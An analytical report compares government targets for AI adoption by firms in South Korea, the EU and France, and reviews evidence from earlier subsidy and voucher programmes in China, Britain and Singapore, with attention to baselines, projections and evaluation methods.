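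In June 2026 four government bodies published a strategy for AI in manufacturing. Under the strategy, the state and companies are to invest 20 trillion won by 2030 and create more than 100 trillion won in value added, according to 뉴스토마토's *AI 입은 제조업…정부, 제조AI 20조 투자로 'AI 공장' 키운다* (2026). The value-added goal is harder to check than a count of users, because it requires estimating how much manufacturers would have produced without AI.

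On 29 October 2026, the government returned to setting targets for adoption rates, but at a much lower level. The SME ministry wants 10% of small manufacturers, or 6,000 firms, to use physical AI by 2030, up from 1%, or 600 firms. It also wants the number of digitalized small manufacturers to rise from 18,000 to 30,000, or from 30% to 50%. 김 (2026) reports in *중기부, AI 도입 중소제조업체 1%에서 10%로 늘리기로* that the ministry plans to spend 5 trillion won on the strategy and supply robots to about 1,000 firms.

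This is hard to reconcile with the 40% target if both count the same kind of AI. Even if 10% of small manufacturers and every larger one used AI in 2030, the overall rate would reach 40% only if larger firms made up at least a third of all manufacturers, and they are a small minority. The two targets are compatible if the 40% also includes software that never controls a machine, such as a program that forecasts orders. However, 김 also calls the 10% simply the "AI adoption rate", so it is unclear how strictly the ministry will apply the word "physical".

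| Announced | Unit | Starting point | Goal | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Companies | 1% | 30% | 2030 |
| February 2025 | Small firms | Not given | Apparently 50% | 2027 |
| September 2025 | Manufacturers | Under 5% | 40% | 2030 |
| September 2025, according to People's Daily | Industry | Not given | 70% | 2030 |
| October 2026 | Small manufacturers using physical AI | 1% | 10% | 2030 |

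Officials may soon face more pressure to show results. Financial News (2026) reported in September that the AI committee had developed a system to evaluate what each ministry's AI policies achieve.

### Is the starting point 1% or 28%?

Estimates of how many Korean firms already use AI differ even more than the targets. Part of the reason is timing. The industry ministry's 1% dates from early 2023, while the finance ministry's "less than 5%" refers to manufacturers in 2025. (Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yoonchul*, a report from the same day, rounds this to "the current 5%".)

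The best long-running figures come from Statistics Korea's Survey of Business Activities, which covers firms with at least 50 employees and 300 million won in capital. Pyo, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Intangible Investments in Korea from The Survey of Business Activities*, found that an average of 3.5% of these firms had invested in AI from 2017 to 2023. The share rose steeply over that period, from 1.4% (173 firms) to 5.9% (865 firms), so the average is a poor baseline for a target set in 2025.

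The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a far higher figure of 28% for firms with ten or more employees, the highest among its members. In *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, Jiyeun Chang of the Korea Labor Institute also cites 28%, from a 2022 government survey, but warns that it may exaggerate adoption by companies because the survey counted employees' personal use of AI as well as official company use.

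The Survey of Business Activities put AI adoption at only 4.2% in 2022, about a seventh of the other survey's figure for the same year. Firm size cannot explain the gap, because the survey leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees, which should raise its adoption rate. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from the IMF and the Bank of Korea, found that larger firms were more likely to adopt AI, even after accounting for age, industry and other technology. Most of the difference must come from what each survey counts as AI use, or from how it selects and questions firms.

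Almost every firm can count as an adopter if personal use by one employee is enough. A Bank of Korea study from August 2025 found that 51.8% of workers had used generative AI for work. If users were spread randomly, 99.9% of firms with ten employees would have at least one. Users cluster in offices and technology firms, so the true share would be lower. Still, South Korea may already have passed 70% by this loose definition, without any change in how its factories work.

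A more recent survey puts adoption between these extremes. The Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology found that 79.2% of over 1,200 manufacturers had not adopted AI, according to People's Daily, so about 20.8% had. That is over four times the finance ministry's figure from the previous year. Adoption may have grown quickly, but the institute may also have used a looser definition or surveyed larger firms.

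Most firms that have adopted AI still make limited use of it. A Korean software policy institute surveyed 982 such firms and found that only 123, or 12.5%, used it throughout the company, according to Bizhankook's *Government screams 'AI is the future'*. The rest were just starting or used it in a few departments.

### How far from 70%?

The table shows how much adoption would have to rise from each possible baseline to reach 70%. The baselines cover different firms and years, so they do not show a trend.

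| Baseline | Firms covered | Rate | Points short of 70% | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry, 2023 | Companies | 1% | 69 | 70 times |
| Business survey, 2017–2023 average | 50 or more employees | 3.5% | 66.5 | 20 times |
| Finance ministry, 2025 | Manufacturers | Under 5% | Over 65 | Over 14 times |
| Business survey, 2023 | 50 or more employees | 5.9% | 64.1 | 12 times |
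| Technology institute, 2026 | Manufacturers | 20.8% | 49.2 | 3.4 times |
| OECD | 10 or more employees | 28% | 42 | 2.5 times |

The same target can be close to a forecast or very ambitious, depending on the baseline. In the business survey, ln(A/(1 − A)), whose yearly rise measures speed on a logistic curve, rose by about 0.25 a year between 2017 and 2023. At that rate, adoption would reach about 27% in 2030, close to the original 30% target. Reaching 70% would require twice that yearly rise for seven years.

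If the starting point is instead 28% in 2022, adoption growing at the same speed would reach about 75% in 2030, and the government could meet the 70% target without speeding up adoption.

Most of this trend predates the spread of ChatGPT, so growth may well be faster now. In 2023 the measure rose by 0.37, and at that pace the business survey's rate would reach 46% by 2030, still well short of 70%.

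Manufacturers' plans also suggest that 40% will be difficult to reach. In the technology institute's survey, only 18.6% of firms without AI had definite plans to introduce it soon. Even if all of them did, the adoption rate would rise by only 14.7 points, to 35.5%. More firms could decide to adopt AI before 2030, but to reach 40%, the government would have to persuade some that currently have no definite plans.

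### The 30,000 smart factories

South Korea's smart-factory programme helped small and medium-sized manufacturers digitalize production, with a goal of 30,000 smart factories by 2022. It had completed that many conversions by the end of the year, according to Jiyeun Chang.

The October 2026 strategy gives reason to doubt that 30,000 conversions meant 30,000 digitalized manufacturers. Almost four years after the programme reached that number, the SME ministry counts only 18,000 small manufacturers as digitalized, and it hopes to reach 30,000 in 2030. At least 12,000 of the conversions therefore do not correspond to a separate firm in the current count. Some firms may have converted several plants or received support more than once, others may have closed or grown too large to count, and the ministry may have adopted a stricter definition.

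The total of 30,000 also counts smart factories of every level equally, from plants that have only begun to record their output digitally to those whose machines adjust themselves. It does not show how many plants stayed at the basic level, or whether the programme raised output, reduced defects or changed employment.

Chang describes how AI affected individual manufacturers, though these cases are not an evaluation of the programme. One maker of electronic components used AI to check its capacitors and cut its inspection staff from 20–30 people to two or three. The existing workers took on more skilled jobs, such as managing the AI and analysing data. Chang also reports that studies of Korean data have not found that AI reduces overall employment, possibly because new jobs have replaced those lost or because it is too early to see an effect.

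The finance ministry's 2026 budget proposal nevertheless raised spending on smart factories by 84.9%, from 236.1 billion to 436.6 billion won.

### Are firms with AI more productive because of it?

South Korea's National Assembly Budget Office estimated that firms using AI were 5.07% more productive than those that weren't. The gap was 5.63% in services, according to Bizhankook, which presents the estimate as evidence that AI affects productivity.

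The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the gap, because the firms that adopted AI were already different. Soo Jung Chang and colleagues found that adopters tended to be larger, younger and more innovative, and to make more use of other digital technologies. A firm with good managers and plenty of cash may buy AI sooner than its rivals, but it may also have been more productive even without AI.

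Pyo and colleagues show how much the measured link between AI and productivity depends on the method. In their raw data, firms with AI produced an average of 231 million won of value added per employee, twice as much as firms without it. The gap shrank to 1.7% after they accounted for each firm's productivity the year before, its size and other characteristics. It was 1.0% when they also removed lasting differences between firms, in effect comparing each firm with itself over time. Two other methods gave small negative results. None of the four estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

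These results do not rule out an effect from AI. The margin of error around the 1.0% estimate runs from a loss of about 3.5% to a gain of about 5.5%, a range that includes the Budget Office's figure. Pyo and colleagues also note that productivity may fall before it rises, as firms spend time and money learning to use a new technology. Their data end in 2023, before most firms had much experience with generative AI.

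Even if the whole 5.07% were due to AI, raising adoption among manufacturers from 5% to the 40% target would increase their total output by only about 1.8%, assuming that adopters were of average size. Manufacturing value added was 632 trillion won in 2025, so the increase would be worth about 11 trillion won a year. The June 2026 strategy's goal of 100 trillion won by 2030 would require an average of 20 trillion a year if the government counts the total over five years, and far more if it means 100 trillion in 2030 alone. Meeting that goal would require AI to spread well beyond 40% of manufacturers, be concentrated in the largest ones, or raise productivity by much more than the Budget Office estimated.

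## The European Union's 75% target and France's targets by firm size

The European Union has kept the same adoption target since 2022 and publishes its method and yearly results, so its progress is much easier to follow than China's or South Korea's. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) calls for at least 75% of enterprises to have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing, big data and artificial intelligence by 2030. A firm that keeps its accounts in an online program and has never used AI can therefore count as much as one that runs its factory with AI.

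The Decision set up the Digital Decade programme, which also has targets for skills, networks and public services. The 75% target applies to the Union as a whole, so no single country has to reach it.

### One target, four adoption rates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out how to measure each technology in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023). A firm counts as using cloud computing if it has at least one of six types of service, such as accounting software, security software or a hosted database, and as using AI if it has at least one AI technology. Big data originally meant analysing unusually large datasets, but since the 2024 report the Commission has counted any firm that performs data analytics, a broader category.

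That list has no indicator for firms that use at least one of the three, although the Decision defines the target that way. The Commission now also publishes this combined rate. Its *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) forecasts all four rates, assuming governments take no further action.

| Technology | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Year it reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
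| AI | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |
| Cloud computing | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |

The Commission also draws the path each rate would have to follow to reach 75% in 2030. In 2025 the combined rate was exactly on its path, but the AI rate was about half the 39.1% its path required. Whether the EU is on schedule or far behind therefore depends on whether cloud computing and analytics count toward the target. Legally they do, but the Commission also compares AI alone with 75% and describes the EU as below target.

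Subtracting the AI rate from the combined rate shows that 43.2% of firms use cloud computing or analytics but not AI, which is more than two-thirds of the firms that count towards the target. To reach 75%, the EU needs another 11.8% of firms to adopt any of the three technologies, which need not be AI.

### What Eurostat asks firms

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, collects the figures in a yearly survey of firms' use of computers and online sales. The results cover only firms with ten or more employees, which leaves out most European businesses. The Decision refers simply to "Union enterprises", so the Commission measures a narrower group than the legal target covers.

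The survey's AI technologies include software that analyses text, transcribes speech, recognizes images, finds patterns in data (data mining), automates workflows, or generates text, speech, pictures or video, as well as robots that move by themselves. Analysing text was the most common use across the EU in 2025, at 11.8% of firms. In Ireland the most common use was data mining, at 10.8%, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from the national statistics office (CSO).

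A firm needs to use only one AI technology to count as an adopter, so a firm that uses AI only to transcribe meetings qualifies. The Commission cites an OECD study that found 11% of manufacturing firms used AI in 2024, up from 7% in 2021. Most of the adopters used it for language and office work, and fewer used it for tasks closer to production, such as inspecting parts with image recognition.

The list of technologies may also have grown between the last two surveys. Creating pictures, video or sound was the second most common use in 2025, at 9.5%. It was not among the top three in 2024, when the third, transcribing speech, stood at 4.8%, according to EU Reporter. Yet the Commission reports that text analysis grew the most, by 4.9 points. So either picture, video and sound generation was already between 4.6% and 4.8% in 2024, or Eurostat didn't ask about it that year. The second explanation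 seems more likely. If so, the longer questionnaire could account for some of the rise in AI adoption, though only through firms that used AI for nothing else on the list.

The measured adoption rate can vary widely with the question asked. In an EU opinion survey from October 2026, 42% of small, medium and mid-sized firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling staff and monitoring performance). That is over twice Eurostat's 2025 figure. Most of these firms described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

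### From 7.7% to 20%

AI adoption barely changed between 2021 and 2023, going from 7.7% to 8.1%, then rose quickly to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the exact 2025 figure as 19.95%.

Large firms are well ahead of small ones. The table shows Eurostat's results by number of employees.

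| Employees | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| 50–249 | 21.0% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| All firms surveyed | 13.5% | 20.0% |

Colajanni (2026) found the same pattern in every country studied in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. The pattern matters a great deal for the target because firms with 10 to 49 employees make up about 83% of those in the survey. Even if every larger firm used AI, about 70% of these small firms would also have to use it for the overall rate to reach 75%.

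Adoption rates vary even more by country than by firm size. In 2025 the highest rates were in Denmark (42%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%), and the lowest in Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Denmark's rate rose 14.5 percentage points in one year, according to Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025).

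TechRound gives 2023 adoption rates of 15.2% for Denmark and 1.5% for Romania, a gap of about 14 percentage points that grew to 37 by 2025. On the logistic measure of speed, Romania adopted AI almost as fast as Denmark, with ln(A/(1 − A)) rising by 1.3 over those two years, compared with 1.4 in Denmark. The gap widened because Denmark was on a steeper part of the curve. At its recent speed, Romania would reach Denmark's 2025 rate in about four years.

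### A line and a curve from the same figures

The simplest projection is that the EU's rate keeps rising by 6.5 points a year, as it did between 2024 and 2025. It would then reach 52.5% in 2030 and pass 75% in 2034.

The alternative is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. On that curve, ln(A/(1 − A)) rose by 0.47, from −1.86 in 2024 to −1.39 in 2025. Five more rises of that size would bring it to 0.97 in 2030, or an adoption rate of 72.5%. The EU would pass 75% in 2031, one year late.

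Both methods fit the two figures perfectly, yet they end up 20 points apart. The choice of starting year matters just as much.

| Years used for the trend | Straight line, 2030 | Logistic curve, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 35% | 50% |
| 2023–2025 | 50% | 77% |
| 2024–2025 | 52.5% | 72.5% |

Only one of these six projections reaches the target. The curve also depends on its assumed ceiling. If at most 80% of firms could ever find a use for AI, the curve based on the 2024 and 2025 figures would reach 64% in 2030.

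Past results don't clearly favour either method. Projecting the 2025 rate from the 2023 and 2024 figures would have given 19% with a line and almost 22% with a curve, and the actual rate was 20%. The 2026 figure may not show which is better either, since the line gives 26.5% and the curve 28.6%. Eurostat published the last results on 11 December 2025, so the next ones are probably due soon. By 2028 the two projections will be 39.5% and about 51%, and it should be obvious which is closer.

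The Commission forecasts 54.3% for 2030, which is close to the straight-line projection, although its research centre, the JRC, estimates S-curves for the spread of digital technologies. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% that rises from 20% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030 has a speed of about 0.31 a year. That is faster than the average since 2021 but much slower than the latest year, so the Commission is in effect assuming that the recent surge won't last.

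The Commission may be right, but its earlier forecast is a reason for caution. In 2023 it expected only 20% of firms to use AI by 2030 on current trends, according to a text republished by IEU Monitoring (2023). Firms reached that level in 2025. When the Commission made the forecast, the available data showed almost no growth in adoption, and generative AI was just beginning to spread.

Each year the European Commission compares the latest results with the projected paths set out in its *Communication establishing the Union-level projected trajectories for the digital targets* (2023). The comparison can reveal a sudden slowdown, but it is a poor basis for declaring the AI rate off track with five years to go, because a reasonable change in method can move the 2030 forecast by 20 points or more. Publishing a range would be more honest, and the range would currently include both a clear failure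 and a narrow success.

### Reports, roadmaps and money

The Commission relies on reporting and negotiation. It can't order businesses to use AI, and the Decision doesn't let it fine countries whose businesses don't. Each member state had to submit a national roadmap by 9 October 2023, listing its policies, their expected effects and their funding. The Commission reports on progress every year and recommends changes. Governments adjust their roadmaps every second year, or explain why they see no need to.

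If a country drifts far from its planned path, either it or the Commission can open a "structured dialogue", which ends in jointly agreed conclusions. This puts less pressure on officials than the Emirati system of assessing ministers, but it leaves a public record of which governments have responded. According to the main text of *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, governments addressed 64% of the Commission's 186 country-specific recommendations in 2025, but only 11% of the recommendations led to significant policy changes.

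The roadmaps contain 1,934 measures worth €289.3 billion, of which €205.9 billion is public money. Only about 34 measures, worth €1.4 billion or roughly 0.5% of the total, target AI specifically. Broader programmes to digitalize small firms are worth €48.4 billion, and some of these programmes may help with AI.

The EU's next long-term budget could give the recommendations more weight. The Commission has proposed that, from 2028, the measures in EU-funded national spending plans should help carry out the recommendations. A government that ignored advice on AI adoption might then find it harder to get its plan approved. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the budget.

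### The Apply AI strategy

The Commission's main programme for adoption is the Apply AI strategy of October 2025. It covers the public sector and ten industries, including health care, energy, farming and defence. Its central idea is an "AI-first principle", under which organizations consider using AI whenever they make a strategic decision. They can still decide against it, so the principle is much less demanding than a quota.

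For small firms, the strategy relies on the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of advice centres that the Commission is turning into "Experience Centres for AI". A firm can try a system there before paying for it, and get help finding funding. The Commission also wants the hubs to connect firms with its "AI factories", which offer computing power, and with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

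This approach suits the reasons firms give for not adopting AI. Among those that had considered AI and decided against it, 71% said they lacked the expertise, 53% were unsure of the legal consequences and 49% worried about data protection (firms could give several reasons). Hubs can help with expertise and explain the law, but they can't make the law clearer.

National governments have been slow with their part of that work. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, each country must name authorities to enforce the rules, and these could also help firms understand what is allowed. By late April 2026, the European Commission knew of only ten countries out of 27 that had done so. The EU is urging small firms to adopt AI before many of them know who will supervise them.

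### France's three targets

France has set targets for AI alone, and they vary by firm size. In July 2025 the government launched *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan that aims for 100% of large companies, 80% of small, medium and mid-sized ones, and 50% of very small ones (those with fewer than ten employees) to use AI by 2030. The plan relies mostly on persuasion and training, with 300 "AI ambassadors" from business and a goal of training 15 million people by 2030.

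France's targets are more ambitious than the EU's. Among firms with ten or more employees, the group that Eurostat surveys, France would need at least 80% to use AI, whereas the EU would accept 75% using any of three technologies. Separate targets also prevent the government from meeting its goal with large companies alone, and they keep adoption among larger firms from being hidden in an average. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 firms are very small and the other 50 are larger. If France met its targets, about 475 of the very small firms and 40 of the larger ones would use AI. The overall rate would be only about 52%, which would obscure the 80% rate among the larger firms.

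France's statistics office, INSEE, found that 6% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when the EU average was 13.5%. A straight line through the French figures reaches 34% in 2030, while a logistic curve reaches about 75%. The plan looks hopeless if adoption follows the straight line, but only slightly too optimistic if it follows the curve. Both projections are rough, because a rounding error of half a point matters a lot when the rate is 6%.

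The existing statistics don't match the French categories well. Eurostat's survey leaves out very small firms, so the government needs another source to check its 50% target for them. Eurostat also counts any firm with 250 or more employees as large, whereas French statisticians usually reserve the term for companies with at least 5,000 and call those in between mid-sized. In 2024 about a third of French firms with 250 or more employees used AI, but that figure combines mid-sized companies, whose target is 80%, with large ones, whose target is 100%.

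France would miss its 100% target if even one large company did not use AI. Most large companies will probably qualify easily if using one tool in one department is enough.

### Objections and the overdue review

Critics of the EU target have mostly accepted the idea of measuring adoption and objected to the details. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that generally favours wider use of data and AI, praised the Commission for trying to measure its own success or failure, but proposed changes to several of the draft indicators.

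The Commission partly conceded the point when it adopted the indicators, calling them the best measurements available at the time and promising to check whether later versions could reflect the targets more fully. But redefining an indicator partway through the decade, as in the switch from big data to data analytics, makes it harder to tell how much of the progress is real.

Business representatives worry instead that firms may adopt AI and gain little from it. Vladimír Dlouhý, the president of Eurochambres, argues in a foreword to Colajanni's paper that the true test is whether firms turn technology into productivity and growth. The Commission agrees that broad adoption matters because it drives productivity, but it measures only adoption, and the Digital Decade has no targets for productivity or growth.

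The target may also conflict with the EU's wish to depend less on foreign technology. The Commission says Europe relies heavily on a handful of outside companies for AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips those services use. A firm that buys an American chatbot and stores its data with an American cloud provider helps the EU meet the 75% target but also deepens that dependence. The Commission is trying to build up European supply with large shared computing centres and new laws on chips and cloud services. That may work over time, but firms buying AI this year will mostly choose from existing products.

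The Commission could settle some of these questions when it reviews the targets and their definitions, which the Decision required it to do by 30 June 2026. It had begun preparing a year earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital decade* (2025). But on 17 June 2026 it wrote that the review would come "later in 2026" and might lead to new targets. A separate target for AI would be an obvious candidate. It would make the 75% much more meaningful, but while the EU is on schedule to meet the current target, it has made barely half the expected progress towards 75% for AI alone.

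## Earlier adoption and subsidy programmes and their measured effects

The main AI adoption targets run to 2027 or 2030, so it is too early to say what they achieved. China, Britain, Singapore and Italy have run older programmes to get firms to modernize, and evaluations of the participating firms offer some guide.

### Targets without money

To isolate the effect of a target, a government would have to announce one for some industries and not others, without giving either group money or new rules. Governments seldom do this. More typically, they combine targets with other support, as China did in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council announced in May 2015. The plan aimed to move ten industries, from robotics to medicines, towards higher-value products, and early versions set market shares for Chinese firms to reach at home and abroad. It also brought subsidies, preferential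 loans and advantages in government purchasing, according to SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre.

*When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to separating the effect of the announcement from that of the subsidies. It covers small and medium-sized technology firms listed on NEEQ, a Chinese market for smaller companies. After 2015, firms in the targeted industries borrowed significantly more from banks than firms in other industries, but their direct subsidies did not rise significantly. Banks may have taken the plan as a sign of where the state wanted money to go, and some analysts see the 70% target for AI as the same kind of signal.

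The extra credit didn't clearly help innovation. Firms whose mix of capital and labour suited their region normally applied for more patents, about 9% more for each standard deviation of better fit. In the targeted industries, this advantage almost disappeared after 2015. The change was strongest in 2015 and 2016 and was no longer significant from 2017, so Hua and colleagues attribute much of it to signalling and short-term shifts in resources.

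An announcement may therefore redirect private money for a year or two even without new subsidies. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a target, however, because preferential loans were one of the plan's tools. Better tests may come, since systematic study of Chinese industrial policy is "still in its infancy" (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026, *Industrial policy and technology linkages*).

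### Made in China 2025 and productivity

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, tested whether the whole package made firms more productive. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that wasn't:

Effect = (treated after − treated before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose sales per worker rise from 100 to 115 in firms that join a programme and from 90 to 102 in firms that don't. The estimated effect is 15 − 12, or 3. The first group's initial ten-point lead cancels out. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

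China's government never published a list of the firms it supported under the plan. Branstetter and Li therefore searched listed companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 and treated any manufacturer that mentioned Made in China 2025 as a beneficiary. Their main sample covers 1,657 manufacturers from 2011 to 2018, including 718 beneficiaries. The table converts their main estimates into approximate percentages.

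| Outcome | Estimated effect | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All subsidies received | −10% | No |
| Subsidies for innovation | +20% | Yes |
| Research spending as a share of sales | +0.45 percentage points | Yes |
| Sales per employee | −2.6% | No |
| Total factor productivity | +1.1% | No |

Beneficiaries got more money for innovation but no more money overall, which suggests that officials changed the purpose of subsidies more than the amount. Research spending averaged 3.9% of sales across the sample, so a rise of 0.45 points is substantial. The study detected no gain in total factor productivity, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of almost 5%, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the plan.

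Beneficiaries were larger and spent more on research before the plan began, according to SCCEI's brief. Difference-in-differences allows for such a lead as long as it wasn't already growing. Branstetter and Li checked the earlier years and found no obvious sign that research spending or innovation subsidies had been rising faster among future beneficiaries. Patents had been rising faster, so their results for patents are unreliable.

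The comparison group is a bigger limitation. Almost all listed Chinese companies receive some subsidies, so the study compares firms in this programme with firms that had help from other programmes. It therefore measures what Made in China 2025 added, which could be small even if Chinese subsidies as a whole had a large effect. The main analysis also stops in 2018, because firms mentioned the plan much less once the trade war with the United States began. Extending it to 2021 gave similar results, but that was four years before the plan's end date.

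### Chinese subsidies more broadly

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined all direct subsidies to listed Chinese companies, which grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Less productive firms tended to receive more, and their productivity growth was lower afterwards. Even subsidies for research or equipment upgrades were not linked to higher productivity growth later.

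Employment did rise with subsidies, which may be part of the explanation. Some of the money was explicitly for preserving jobs, and a firm that keeps workers it doesn't need has lower output per worker. The three economists call their analysis largely descriptive, since a struggling firm may attract subsidies and also grow slowly for reasons unrelated to the subsidies.

The InnoCom programme cuts taxes for Chinese firms whose research spending passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a substantial part of the research spending firms reported was relabelled from other expenses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and some of the reported rise in research spending under Made in China 2025 may also be relabelled expenses.

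The choice of method can also determine the result, as in two studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant for small technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched recipients with similar firms and found that the grant increased patenting. Wang, Li and Furman had the fund's internal records and used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it. They found no effect on patenting. Regression discontinuity is usually more convincing than matching, because applicants on either side of a cut-off tend to differ very little.

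Some Chinese subsidies have disappointed, but Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) found in *Gains from Targeting?* that one for advanced capital equipment raised investment and improved several measures of firms' performance, especially among firms short of finance. They attribute its success partly to subsidizing particular products instead of favoured firms. AI vouchers like Shanghai's are closer to this model, although a firm that rents AI chips for a year has no lasting equipment afterwards.

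### The AI pilot zones

In 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology began designating cities as National New Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zones, and it set up 18, according to *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*. The zones demonstrate AI technology, test policies and create scenarios for using AI. Because most cities never became zones, researchers can compare the two groups.

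*Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* estimates the zones' effects on firms in 260 cities from 2011 to 2022. One outcome is an index of "green R&D efficiency", which concerns research on environmental technology. The estimated effect on this index is 0.163 before any controls, 0.054 after adjusting for firms' age, size, debt and other characteristics, and 0.017 in the last version of the analysis.

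About nine-tenths of the apparent effect therefore came from other differences between firms, cities or years. The remaining 0.017 is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about 0.005 to 0.029. The zones may not have caused this remaining effect if the chosen cities were already improving faster than the rest.

There is good reason to suspect that they were. *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance* lists the first three zones as Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which are not typical Chinese cities. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance*, which evaluates a separate set of AI zones, acknowledges systematic differences between pilot cities and others. As with the listed firms, the comparison would cancel out a constant lead but not a growing one.

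Suppose productivity grows by 6% a year in the chosen cities and 4% in the others, both before and after the ministry picks them. Over the next three years the first group gains 19.1% and the second 12.5%. A difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the 6.6-point gap to the zones even if they had no effect. Researchers can detect this by looking at earlier years, when the gap would already have been widening. The estimates above don't rule it out, because controlling for firms' characteristics doesn't show that productivity in the two groups of cities had been growing at the same rate.

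Even if trends were parallel before 2019, the pandemic could bias the results. It began within a year of the first designations, and cities with many software and finance firms could move work online more easily. If those cities were also more likely to become zones, their resilience could look like an effect of AI policy.

Researchers have used the same short list of cities to explain a wide range of outcomes. One paper finds that the zones reduced the risk of crashes in companies' share prices, and *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* uses them to study food supply. If a policy does nothing and researchers test its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they should still expect to find about one positive or negative "effect". There are also at most 18 treated cities, so an unrelated boom in two or three of them could affect many of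 the results. The zones may have helped, but these papers are weak evidence that they did, and none of the outcomes above is output per worker.

### Britain's software vouchers

Hardly any firms took part in Britain's Help to Grow: Digital. The government budgeted £296 million to help small and medium-sized firms buy software and become more productive. It aimed to support 100,000 of the 500,000 firms it estimated were eligible over about three and a half years. A voucher covered half the price of approved software for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000.

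The scheme opened in January 2022 and closed to applications in February 2023. The figures come from the official evaluation, RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023).

| Stage | Firms | Share of the 100,000 planned |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,507 | 1.5% |
| Received a voucher | 1,377 | 1.4% |
| Redeemed it | 830 | 0.8% |

The scheme ran for less than a third of its planned life, but at an even pace it should have reached almost 30,000 firms in its first year. The government closed it because take-up was too low to justify the cost to taxpayers, according to the UK government's *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*. The scheme cost £19.8 million, according to a letter to an MP from the minister, Hollinrake (2024), which corrected an earlier figure of £31.4 million. The discounts came to only about £824,000. Total spending was almost £24,000 for each redeemed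 voucher, and the average voucher was worth £992, though the money also paid for a website with free advice.

RSM UK Consulting found several reasons for the low take-up. Many firms had never heard of the scheme. It at first covered only accounting and customer-management software, and added online sales software six months later. Firms with fewer than five employees could not apply at the start, but made up 46% of redeemers once admitted. Businesses and their advisers also wanted one-to-one help, which the government had planned but not yet introduced when it closed the scheme.

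The vouchers mostly reached firms that already knew what they wanted. Six of 17 voucher users interviewed said they would have bought the software anyway. In a separate survey, 75% of respondents said they wouldn't have, but only 9% of the firms contacted replied. By either measure, some of the money paid for purchases that would have happened without it, which economists call deadweight.

Nobody knows whether the software raised productivity. The evaluators had planned to use a comparison group but dropped it when the scheme closed early. In their survey, 60% of firms reported saving time, while 73% reported no change in unit costs. These answers are encouraging at best, as they come from a small group of volunteers.

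The target still did some good, because the government had said how many firms it wanted to reach and counted each voucher, so it could see the failure within a year and stop spending. A target with no definition or starting figure would have made that harder.

### Singapore's productivity grants

Singapore offered small firms a similar programme, with much better results. Its SMEs Go Digital programme includes a Start Digital grant for basic tools such as accounting software and a Productivity Solutions Grant for more advanced ones. Under both, officials select suitable products and the government pays part of the cost.

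*Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023), by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, uses yearly data on firms from 2017 to 2020. It compares recipients with non-recipients, and recipients of larger grants with recipients of smaller ones, adjusting for lasting differences between firms, sector trends and other government support. An average productivity grant raised value added per worker by 3.0% and revenue by 2.2%. Employment rose by 1.0%, so the productivity gain didn't come from cutting staff. The basic grant raised value added per worker by 1.8%.

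Singapore's productivity grant helped the smallest firms most, with a gain of 6.4% for those with annual revenue below S$1 million. Software made for a particular sector, such as digital ordering for restaurants, raised value added per worker by 4.0%, compared with 2.4% for generic software. This fits British firms' complaint that the choice was too narrow. Singapore had tools for 15 sectors by 2020 and paid up to 80% of the cost during the pandemic. According to the evaluation, 12,730 firms took up the grant, about 15 times as many as redeemed a British voucher, although Singapore is a far smaller country.

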